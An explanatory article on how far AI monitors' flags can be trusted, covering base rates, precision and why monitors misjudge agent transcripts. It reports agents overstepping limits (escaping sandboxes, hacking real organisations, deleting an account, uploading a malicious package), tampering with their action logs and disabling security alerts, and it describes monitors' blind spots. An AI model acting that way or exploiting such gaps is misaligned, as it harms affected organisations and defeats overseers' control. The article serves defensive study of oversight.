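# False alarms in AI monitoring: how far a monitor's flags can be trusted, and how one flag spreads

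## What an automated monitor does and what a flag means

An AI monitor is software, often itself a language model, that reads records of what AI systems do and reports behaviour that looks wrong. Most of the monitored systems are agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by running code, opening websites or editing files, with little human involvement. The record of an agent's work is called a transcript, and it contains the agent's messages, its use of tools and, if the developer keeps it, its written reasoning. A flag is the monitor's report that a particular transcript needs attention, and someone still has to check whether the report is correct.

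Developers rely on monitors mainly because agents produce far more transcripts than people can read. In late 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was searching its own records for cases where its agents had entered outside systems without authorisation. The Indian Express puts the material at 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and the cost of the search at more than $500,000 a day, even with AI doing much of the sifting. Everyday conversations are also too numerous for people to review. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI reviewers that work through millions of them, including some with faults that the users apparently could not perceive.

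Long tasks are also hard to monitor, because each step may look harmless and the trouble may show only when someone reads the steps together. After incidents with a model built for long-running work, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards around trajectory-level monitoring, its term for reviewing the whole sequence of actions.

### What goes in, what comes out and who receives it

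Monitors differ a good deal in what they read. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the company's internal monitoring system, and a news summary, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lists the inputs. The component that needs the least compute uses small classifiers called probes to read activations, the numbers inside a model as it computes. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can go further back through the transcripts and run code to test the evidence. For sensitive work, such as training runs, the system also compares the transcript with network logs and with telemetry, the measurements that machines record automatically.

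These inputs are not equally reliable, because the agent wrote some of them. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), an experiment on agents that cheat at their tasks, researchers showed a monitor different views of the same saved runs. One view contained only the task and the agent's final report. Another added the complete log of actions and results, as recorded by the host computer. In both views, the researchers marked the agent's own text as untrusted. This precaution is sensible because an agent that has cheated can still write a tidy final report, and a monitor that sees nothing else has little evidence of the cheating.

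Network logs and telemetry are valuable partly because they come from outside the conversation, but logs are better evidence only if the agent cannot alter them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that, according to the investigation, about a fifth of those agents had tried to alter the logs of their actions.

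A monitor's output may be a single number. A probe, for example, produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the monitor raises a flag. Other monitors assign a category, such as "unauthorised access", or a severity, which determines how quickly someone hears about the flag. The most detailed output is a written report that explains what went wrong and quotes the evidence. A quotation makes a flag easier to check than a score alone does, because it shows the reader where to look and takes only a minute or two to compare with the transcript.

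Who receives a flag depends on where the agent is working. Inside OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit, high-priority security alerts typically reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes if paging is switched on. Separate alignment reviewers compare reports across cases to look for serious failures and recurring patterns. Outside the company, flags go to the user, and a business customer can also have them sent to its own security team. OpenAI's human reviewers do not routinely see these flags.

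Some flags are only counted, and no one looks at them individually. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks flags across the steps of a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. A rising count could mean that the model has changed or that the monitor has made a batch of mistakes.

### Before the action or after it

Offline monitoring reviews an agent's actions afterwards, while blocking monitoring can stop an action before it happens. The Indian Express gives an example of blocking from METR, a research organisation that studies AI safety. One AI system reads each action that an agent proposes, and if the action looks potentially harmful, the system pauses the run and sends the case to a person.

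The effect of a monitor's mistake depends on when the monitor runs. A false alarm from a blocking monitor halts acceptable work until someone clears it. A false alarm from an offline monitor takes up a reviewer's time but has little other effect until somebody acts on it. The disadvantage of an offline monitor is that even a correct flag may come too late to prevent anything. In September 2026, a model in one of OpenAI's training runs found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no access. NDTV Profit reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is quick for a human response, but the model had already connected.

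OpenAI tends to separate blocking from monitoring, and the summary of its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists "blocking safeguards" and "monitoring" as different measures. Its monitoring for customers has elements of both. According to its developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reads an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously. The agent continues without waiting for the result, so it may complete an action before the monitor flags it. The system can still stop the conversation to prevent any further actions.

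What the system can do depends on how a customer's software connects to the model. For some types of request, it can detect that a conversation is continuing and block it. For others, it can send an alert but cannot block anything automatically. It does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, an alternative interface.

### What OpenAI says a flag means

According to the same OpenAI documentation, the monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly in consequential situations, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI writes that a flag indicates that the agent's actions need review, but does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against its instructions. OpenAI adds that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and it tells developers to keep their other safeguards, including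 human approval for consequential actions.

OpenAI tells ordinary users much the same. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a help page for people using its Astra models, explains that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, and asks users to compare the monitor's findings with what they had intended the agent to do.

A monitor's judgement is provisional until the user, or someone else who knows the task, has reviewed it. Whether deleting a folder was right, for example, depends on what the user wanted. The transcript may not settle that, and the user often has the missing evidence.

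A flag can also correctly identify an action without showing why the agent took it. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which an agent disabled security alerts. According to OpenAI, the user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent mistakenly thought this covered monitoring notifications too. A flag on that record would be correct for a security team's purposes, because the alerts were off, but it would not show that the agent meant to escape oversight.

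So nobody can count correct and incorrect flags without first deciding what behaviour is acceptable. Arora writes of company deployments generally, "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." If an organisation has never written down what its agents may do, two careful reviewers can both read a transcript correctly and still disagree about the same flag.

### The four outcomes and the three rates

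Suppose the boundary is clear and someone has established the truth about every record. Each yes-or-no judgement by a monitor then has four possible outcomes. The invented counts below are for a monitor that has read 1,000 transcripts.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour | 4 (correct flags) | 1 (false negative, or miss) | 5 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 9 (false positives, or false alarms) | 986 (correctly left alone) | 995 |
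| Total | 13 | 987 | 1,000 |

This table gives three rates, each calculated from a different total. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of bad records that the monitor flags, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable records that it flags, here 9 out of 995, or about 0.9%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 4 out of 13, or about 31%.

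The monitor classifies 990 of the 1,000 records correctly (4 correct flags plus 986 records it correctly left alone), so its accuracy is 99%. Yet 9 of its 13 flags are wrong, meaning that the flagged agent was doing acceptable work. Accuracy is also a poor guide here because a monitor that never flagged anything would score higher, with 995 records right, even though it would catch nothing.

Researchers who build detectors usually report recall at a fixed false positive rate. *HACKTRACE* (2026) studies models that take shortcuts in programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. At a single threshold set to give 1% false positives, one detector in the study caught 92% of the shortcuts across the whole test set, but 71% in the part where the model could edit the tests. Recall therefore depends on the mix of bad behaviour being tested, and a developer whose agents mostly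 misbehave in the harder-to-detect way should expect the lower figure.

False positive rates also vary with the mixture of runs. *Hacking or Just Failing?* counted false alarms separately for agents that honestly succeeded and agents that honestly tried but failed. One of its tests was whether the rate for failures would exceed the rate for successes by more than 10 percentage points. If it does, a monitor checked mainly on successful runs will look better than it is, and the extra false alarms will fall on agents that tried honestly and failed.

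A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on its recall, its false positive rate and how common the bad behaviour is. If a developer truthfully reports that a monitor catches 80% of bad behaviour and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of acceptable records, a reader cannot work out the precision from those figures alone.

### Three questions inside one

Someone who asks whether a monitor can be trusted may want to know whether a particular flag is correct, whether the absence of a flag means nothing happened, or whether a probability the monitor reports means what it appears to mean. A monitor can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

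Precision is an average across a monitor's flags. In the invented table, about three flags in ten are correct, which is a reasonable starting estimate for a reviewer who knows nothing else about a case. To find out whether a particular flag is correct, the reviewer has to read the transcript, which may make the answer quite certain either way.

The absence of a flag is harder to interpret. Of the 987 records that the monitor did not flag, 986 were acceptable, so any one of them was very likely fine. But the remaining record was one of only five bad ones, so the monitor missed one in five. That miss rate matters more to anyone worried that a single serious act went unnoticed, and it may be higher for kinds of behaviour that the monitor's designers did not anticipate. OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements depend on the failures its monitors can detect.

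The absence of a flag can also mean that no monitor was running. According to *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report by Diario TI, the Hugging Face incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. A table of outcomes would not have recorded a miss there, because the monitors never received the transcripts. The Indian Express reports that METR's list of possible failures for its own blocking monitor includes actions that never reach the monitor, actions that fall outside its criteria, actions that evade detection and actions that a human reviewer wrongly clears.

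A developer can find some of what a monitor misses by reviewing activity it did not flag. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI randomly selects 5% of the activity its probes do not flag and sends it for further review. A sample of that size will reveal common misses fairly soon, but a very rare one could go unnoticed for a long time.

Many monitors don't give probabilities. The alert described in OpenAI's documentation, for example, carries a category and some identifiers but no estimate of how likely the concern is to be real. When a monitor does give a probability, it matters how well calibrated it is, meaning how closely the stated probability matches how often the thing turns out to be true. Suppose a monitor assigns a 90% probability of bad behaviour to each of 100 transcripts, and people who check them find that 40 are bad. The monitor may still be useful for sorting, if bad cases are even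 rarer among transcripts with lower scores. But a score of 90% here corresponds to a 40% chance of bad behaviour, so a team that acted on all 100 transcripts expecting about ten mistakes would make 60.

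## Why most flags for rare behaviour are false

A monitor that makes very few mistakes on acceptable transcripts can still be wrong in most of its flags, because acceptable transcripts far outnumber bad ones. In the invented data in the table above, five transcripts in a thousand were bad, and fewer than a third of the flags were correct. The share of correct flags is much lower when the behaviour is rarer.

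### Counting the flags

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts from its agents, and 100 of them contain bad behaviour, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer's monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

The monitor flags 90 of the 100 bad transcripts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 acceptable transcripts, or 9,999. Of the 10,089 total flags, 90 are correct, so precision is about 0.9%, or one correct flag in every 112.

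Better recall would barely raise the monitor's precision. If it caught all 100 bad transcripts, its precision would still be only 1.0%. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more, as these figures for the same invented developer show.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |
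| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

For half its flags to be correct, the monitor can wrongly flag only about one acceptable transcript in 11,000. The table slightly overstates the monitor's performance because it keeps recall at 90% throughout. Developers often reduce false positives by raising the threshold, which usually makes the monitor catch less bad behaviour too.

The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

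### The same calculation in odds

The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds, which here compare the number of bad transcripts with the number of acceptable ones. Before the monitor has read anything, the odds that a transcript is bad are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the odds after a flag:

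posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the recall divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times as often the monitor flags a bad transcript as an acceptable one. For the invented monitor it is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Multiplying the prior odds by 90 gives 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is a probability of about 0.9%, as before.

This version separates the monitor's performance from the rarity of the behaviour. If the developer moved the same monitor to riskier work, where one transcript in 100 was bad, the prior odds would be 1 to 99. With the likelihood ratio still at 90, the posterior odds would be 90 to 99, and precision would be about 48%. For a flag to have even odds of being correct, the likelihood ratio must equal the odds against bad behaviour, which are 9,999 to 1 when one transcript in 10,000 is bad.

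The rule works for unflagged transcripts too. The monitor leaves 10% of bad transcripts and 99% of acceptable ones unflagged, so when a transcript isn't flagged, the odds that it is bad fall by a factor of about ten.

### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson brought this argument into security monitoring through his work on intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate was what limited these systems, contrary to what people had thought. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson credited the idea behind his approach to work Matthews published in 1996 and 1997.

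The longer version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small installation with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it produced 1,000,000 log records and faced two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that same rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and at most about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that security teams should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect. Comparing false alarms with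 the number of harmless events makes almost any detector look good.

He then checked published test results against this requirement. Several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although some systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting it. He had assumed the base rate, and he called for future work to measure it. He did not expect the problem to go away with time, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly. Developers who run more and more agents may face the same problem.

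### Why test results look better

Researchers need bad examples to test a monitor, so their test sets usually contain far more bad behaviour than real work does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted, for example in a web page or an email. In test sets that mixed good and bad runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

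They also tested several detectors, including a simple statistical model that reads which tools an agent uses and a few features of its behaviour. Given a random hijacked run and a random harmless one, it would score the hijacked run higher about 88% of the time. It caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless runs. About half the runs in the test set were attacks, so about 80% of its flags would be correct. If only 2% of runs were attacks, 7.6% of its flags would be correct, or about 12 false flags for every correct one.

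Precision also depended on the type of harmless run. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless but easy to mistake for attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

Abbasi and colleagues found a similar problem with AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that asks a language model to judge each of an agent's actions. On one benchmark, the monitor caught 90% of hijacked runs with a Llama model as the judge and 88% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But it also flagged 17% of harmless runs with Llama and 4% with Claude. At a 2% attack rate, about 10% of the Llama version's flags would be correct, compared with 32% of the Claude version's. On a second benchmark, even the Claude version's flags would be correct only about 5% of the time.

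One detector in the study flagged no harmless runs on the data it was built for, but did no better than chance on a different benchmark. It had apparently learned to recognise wording left by the software that generated the original dataset.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed agent runs with an even larger gap between how reliable its flags were in testing and how reliable they are likely to be in use. In a test set where 87% of runs had failed, 97% to 99% of its flags were correct. If only 5% of runs failed, 25% of its flags would be correct, and if 1% failed, 6% would be. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of alarms were false in four combinations of monitor and dataset. Those shares would be higher wherever unsafe runs were rarer than in the datasets.

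Some researchers now adjust their results to a more realistic base rate, but they have to choose that rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict misconduct before it happens, uses 8%. That figure comes from the share of user queries that are malicious, and the researchers acknowledge that it is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. They call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that only just met both conditions would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. At the invented developer's base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 0.3% of its flags would be correct.

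### Repeated checks on a long task

The invented monitor reads each transcript once, and its 1% false positive rate applies to the whole transcript. Many real monitors check the same task repeatedly. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's AI reviewer checks internal coding work at the end of every turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.

Suppose each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless task, and the errors are independent. A harmless task then has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of getting through 100 checks without a flag, so the monitor flags about 63% of such tasks at least once. If all the invented developer's transcripts were that long, about 634,000 acceptable ones would have a false flag, and precision could not exceed 0.02%. To bring the rate for a whole task back to 1%, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% at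 each check.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to the surveillance of people. At least one false flag becomes likely once the number of innocent people checked, multiplied by the false positive rate, reaches about 1, as it does with 100 checks at a 1% rate.

In practice, a monitor's errors are unlikely to be independent, because successive checks cover much of the same material. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-valuator* that a monitor's scores at different steps generally depend on one another. In the extreme case, if a monitor makes the same judgement about a task every time, 100 checks flag no more tasks than one.

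Most monitors probably fall somewhere in between. Imagine that 2% of harmless tasks contain something the monitor wrongly flags at half its checks, such as a test file full of fake passwords, and that it never flags the other 98%. The false positive rate still averages 1% per check, but all the false flags fall on 2% of the tasks, with about 50 on each. A reviewer who treated those 50 flags as separate pieces of evidence would be badly misled, because they all come from the same mistake.

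False positives accumulate over repeated breast cancer screenings. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* reports that the chance of a false positive was at most 4.1% at any one visit, but the estimated chance of at least one over ten visits was 18.2%. The ten-visit estimate was 45.2% for women with a history of lumps and 17.2% for women without. A monitor's average false positive rate could hide similar differences between kinds of work.

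A developer can avoid assuming that steps are independent by measuring false positives over whole tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. Sadhuka and colleagues use the same definition to set a threshold for a system that detects runs heading for a wrong answer. They take runs known to have succeeded and record each run's highest warning score. For a 1% false positive rate, they choose a threshold that about 1% of those scores would exceed, with a margin for sampling error. The scores already reflect any correlation between steps.

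This requires many successful runs. By their formula, a developer needs at least 299 to keep the false-alarm rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and about 33,000 to keep it below 0.009%, the rate at which half the invented monitor's flags would be correct.

How often a monitor intervenes is also hard to interpret because false positives accumulate over many checks. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and in its "auto mode" a classifier checks each tool call and can block it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on real traffic. If that rate applies to each call and the errors are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would have at least one call wrongly blocked.

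Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". That doesn't follow from the figure alone, because false denials alone could produce the same rate in sessions of ordinary length.

### What OpenAI's alert counts leave open

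In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a real monitoring system larger than the invented example. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories, its word for the records of their work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from deliberate red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious problems such as coherent scheming.

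If a conversation is roughly one trajectory, OpenAI's system raised at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, while the invented monitor flags about one transcript in 100. Even if every moderate alert had been false, the false positive rate at that severity would have been only about 0.01%.

OpenAI's published total of 1,000 alerts doesn't give the monitor's precision, which is the share of alerts that were correct. To calculate that, OpenAI would have to count the correct ones. If 900 were correct, precision would be 90%, and if ten were correct, it would be 1%. Alerts from red-teaming make precision harder to interpret. They may well be correct, but staff decided how many of these deliberate tests to run, so a high share of correct alerts on them would reveal little about alerts on ordinary work.

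The recall is also unknown, because it depends on how many bad trajectories there were in total. If 500 of the alerts were correct, the monitor caught every bad trajectory if there were 500 in total, but only 10% if there were 5,000. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging but covers only behaviour that people had already noticed. The company also says it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended real traffic, which would take separate tests with known bad cases.

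For the same reason, the absence of alerts at the highest severity is hard to interpret, and even a long period without them is weak evidence that a monitor works. If there had been five cases of that severity and misses were independent, a monitor with 90% recall would almost certainly have caught at least one, but a monitor with 10% recall would have missed all five 59% of the time. Axelsson noted that when intrusions are rare enough, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however poor the detector is.

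### Why a flag that is probably wrong can still be useful

Even with a precision of 0.9%, the invented monitor is useful for deciding which transcripts to read, because each flag raises the odds of bad behaviour 90-fold. A reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts will find a bad one in every 112, compared with about one in every 10,000 when picking at random.

At five minutes each, reading all 10,089 flagged transcripts would take about 840 hours and would find 90 of the 100 bad ones. Finding 90 by reading transcripts at random would take about 75,000 hours. Spending 840 hours may be reasonable if the developer is looking for agents that break into other companies' systems, but it is probably too much for finding agents that are slightly careless with files.

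OpenAI accepts some false alarms for this reason. NDTV Profit reports that the company designed its first set of probes to catch as many potential risks as possible and relies on later stages to remove many of the mistakes.

Anthropic has also searched flagged records for serious cases. It used a model to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, looking for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Anthropic reports harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. By the model's grading, most flagged sessions therefore contained nothing that serious, though some may have contained lesser problems. There were still enough serious cases for Anthropic to compare the two ways of approving actions.

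A low-precision flag is much less useful as a reason to act against a particular agent. If the hypothetical developer shut down every flagged task, it would stop about 111 acceptable tasks for each bad one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring every signal makes the detector useless. As a middle course, it proposes policies that include a waiting time. An AI developer can do something similar by responding to a flag with a check that takes little effort, and waiting for the result before doing anything disruptive.

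## How AI monitors misjudge what they read

Many of the 9,999 acceptable transcripts that the hypothetical monitor wrongly flags would probably come from a few kinds of work. Often the transcript lacks the fact that would show whether the agent's action was acceptable, or nobody has decided what the agent is allowed to do. Even when the transcript contains all the evidence, the monitor may give too much weight to a suspicious-looking command or to the agent's explanation.

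### Missing context

An authorised security test and a real attack can produce almost identical transcripts, since in both cases an agent looks for weaknesses in a machine and tries to get in. The difference is that the tester has permission, but the record of it may be in a contract or email that the monitor never receives.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' task was to attack practice machines and retrieve a secret from them. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

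Anthropic then ran three of the transcripts through the classifiers that stop people from using Claude for hacking. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while reading the instructions and before the model had done anything. According to Anthropic, this is probably because the instructions describe an offensive hacking exercise. The classifiers would have prevented all three incidents, but they would presumably also have stopped an exercise that stayed on its practice machines. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much there. Authorised tests also caused many of the moderate alerts that IT Brief UK reported from OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents.

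Sometimes one extra fact is enough to tell two similar cases apart. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a tool for finding AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. In one test, an agent and its "behavioural twin", a second program, run the same script and connect to a remote service in the same pattern. A detector that uses only behaviour has to flag both or neither. The tool distinguishes them by checking the address of the remote service, which shows whether a language model is at the other end. The address doesn't show whether the employee is allowed to run the agent, which depends on the company's policy.

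A monitor cannot check some limits on an agent from a single transcript. Suppose a company lets its agent read customers' medical notes to book appointments but not to set insurance prices. If the agent quotes one customer a high price, the transcript may not reveal whether the notes influenced the price. To find out, someone would have to run the task again without the notes and compare the prices.

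*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues from a formal model that a monitor reading one run at a time cannot enforce this kind of limit without false positives. A developer can accept the false positives and review them, audit samples from different contexts afterwards, or have the monitor compare runs. The developer can also prevent the problem by producing each answer only from data the agent may use for that purpose, but this takes an extra run and may make the answer less useful.

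### Vague limits

In other cases the missing information does not exist, because nobody wrote down what the agent was allowed to do. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the instructions listed the systems the models were allowed to attack. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company. After failing for most of the session, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its user records and deleted an account. In its reasoning, the model treated the real company as part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

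Anthropic calls this reckless, and most people would probably agree that the model should have checked first. But a monitor that compared the attack with the written instructions would have found no list of permitted targets.

Vague exceptions can cause misses too. Auto mode, the Claude Code classifier, has instructions not to block intended hacking exercises. Anthropic ran it on another of the incidents, in which an internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts. The classifier would have blocked only 7% of that model's actions, possibly because the run looked like a normal exercise.

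A rule that is too broad flags ordinary work. The Indian Express describes an OpenAI agent that accessed the Australian Medicare website while gathering publicly available data on medical spending. When the site denied it access by one route, it tried another, and Arora argues that the system should have treated this as a red flag. That seems right for a government site. But agents also try a second route when a link is broken or a program fails to install, so a monitor that raised a flag whenever an agent did this would produce a lot of false alarms. To be useful, the rule would have to specify which refusals an agent must accept.

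Arora also describes a slower problem in which no single step breaks a rule, but an agent gains access to more and more tools and nobody reconsiders whether it still needs them.

### Harmless actions that look harmful

Even when the limits are clear, a monitor can mistake routine maintenance for what an intruder does after breaking in. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a trained detector of hijacked agents and goes through the 14 false positives it produced in testing. Six came from coding tasks, where agents did things like install security patches, run clean-up commands and read logs. Another six came from web tasks. The detector treats visits to sites outside the user's known domains as a warning sign, but agents often visit unfamiliar sites in ordinary browsing. It raised no false alarms in 209 harmless runs of medical tasks.

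The detector rated 12 of the 14 harmless runs more than 99% likely to be attacks, so even a 99% threshold would have prevented only two of the false alarms. To prevent the other 12, the developer would probably need to give the detector different information, such as a record that the user had asked for the patches.

Language models make similar mistakes when they search computer logs for signs of an attack. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports that the models flagged many instances of harmless activity. Judging by their explanations, they were very sensitive to unusual names for files and other system objects, and to large volumes of activity. A backup job that copied thousands of oddly named files would have both features. When the models found a real attack, they usually described it accurately.

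### Labels that depend on intentions

Some labels, such as "deceptive", depend on what an agent was trying to do as well as on what it did. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To apply that label, a researcher has to make claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which they consider difficult at best. They think that for current models there may be no definite answer.

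One of their examples is a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The answers mislead Alice, but the model may have learned only a conditioned response, with no aim of making her believe anything in particular. Role-play is also hard to classify. Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario, where a model may only be following an instruction to play a dishonest character. A prompt can also appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts its earlier statement may be honest both times.

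Smith and colleagues recommend changing a model's circumstances and measuring whether its behaviour changes too. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had done something similar to what Smith and colleagues recommend, re-running parts of the incident transcripts with altered evidence. It wrote that month that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

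Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. When researchers added clearer signs that the environment was real, its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified re-runs, and in about 67% when researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero.

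So whether Opus 4.7 attacked seems to have depended on whether it had been told the attack was unauthorised, not on how real the target looked. Nobody could have established that from the original transcript alone. A monitor's claim that an agent downloaded a real company's user records is therefore better supported than a claim that the agent was deceptive, because a reviewer can check the first claim against the record of what the agent did.

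Written reasoning may help with the second claim. Smith and colleagues consider it a sound basis for labelling deception in late-2025 models, but doubt that it will be enough in future. The Mythos 5 incident somewhat supports that doubt.

### Some kinds of misbehaviour are harder to judge

The frequency of a monitor's mistakes also depends on the kind of misbehaviour it is looking for. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built a test of 3,010 samples in matched pairs, with one bad and one acceptable response to each task. The samples fall into three categories:

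- **Safety and permission violations**, which include harmful answers and insecure code.
- **Sycophancy and bias**, in which a misleading cue pushes a model into a wrong answer. The researchers kept only cases where the same model answered correctly without the cue.
- **Specification gaming**, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the intended task. Two experts had to agree on each case.

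Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source, and measured each one's miss rate (100% minus recall) and false alarm rate (the false positive rate). Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the two rates had a moderate correlation of −0.54), although a few, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, were reasonably balanced.

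Monitors caught safety violations most easily. With sycophancy, they raised few false alarms but missed many cases, perhaps because the cue tends to influence a whole answer, not just one sentence. Specification gaming fell in between, and results varied widely across monitors.

Yang and colleagues also compared a plain yes-or-no question with a prompt that required the monitor to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported. For safety violations, asking for evidence noticeably reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. The researchers suggest that asking for quotations encourages monitors to read too much into text that is easy to quote.

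Extra training helped mainly with the type of misbehaviour the monitor had trained on. After Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on safety violations in code, its miss rate for that category fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose to 86%. Training on sycophancy gave low miss rates in almost every category, but the model wrongly flagged 64% to 93% of acceptable samples, depending on which one.

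The rates in real work may be higher or lower than on this benchmark. The benchmark leaves out specification-gaming cases where the experts disagreed, which probably makes it easier than real monitoring. But its acceptable samples respond to the same tasks as the bad ones, so they may be easier to mistake for misbehaviour than most everyday transcripts. Yang and colleagues also focused on cheaper models, and some developers now use stronger ones.

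*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI systems that review scientific papers and found an even larger difference between kinds of claim. Like monitors of AI agents, these systems read a long document and flag what looks wrong. The audit used 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, with 357 errors planted in copies to measure detection and unaltered copies to look for false flags.

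On the unaltered copies, most systems' flags were wrong less than 10% of the time, but flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues such as internal contradictions. These figures are the share of flags that were wrong, though Zubeldia and colleagues call them false-positive rates. They equal 100% minus precision if unclear cases count as correct.

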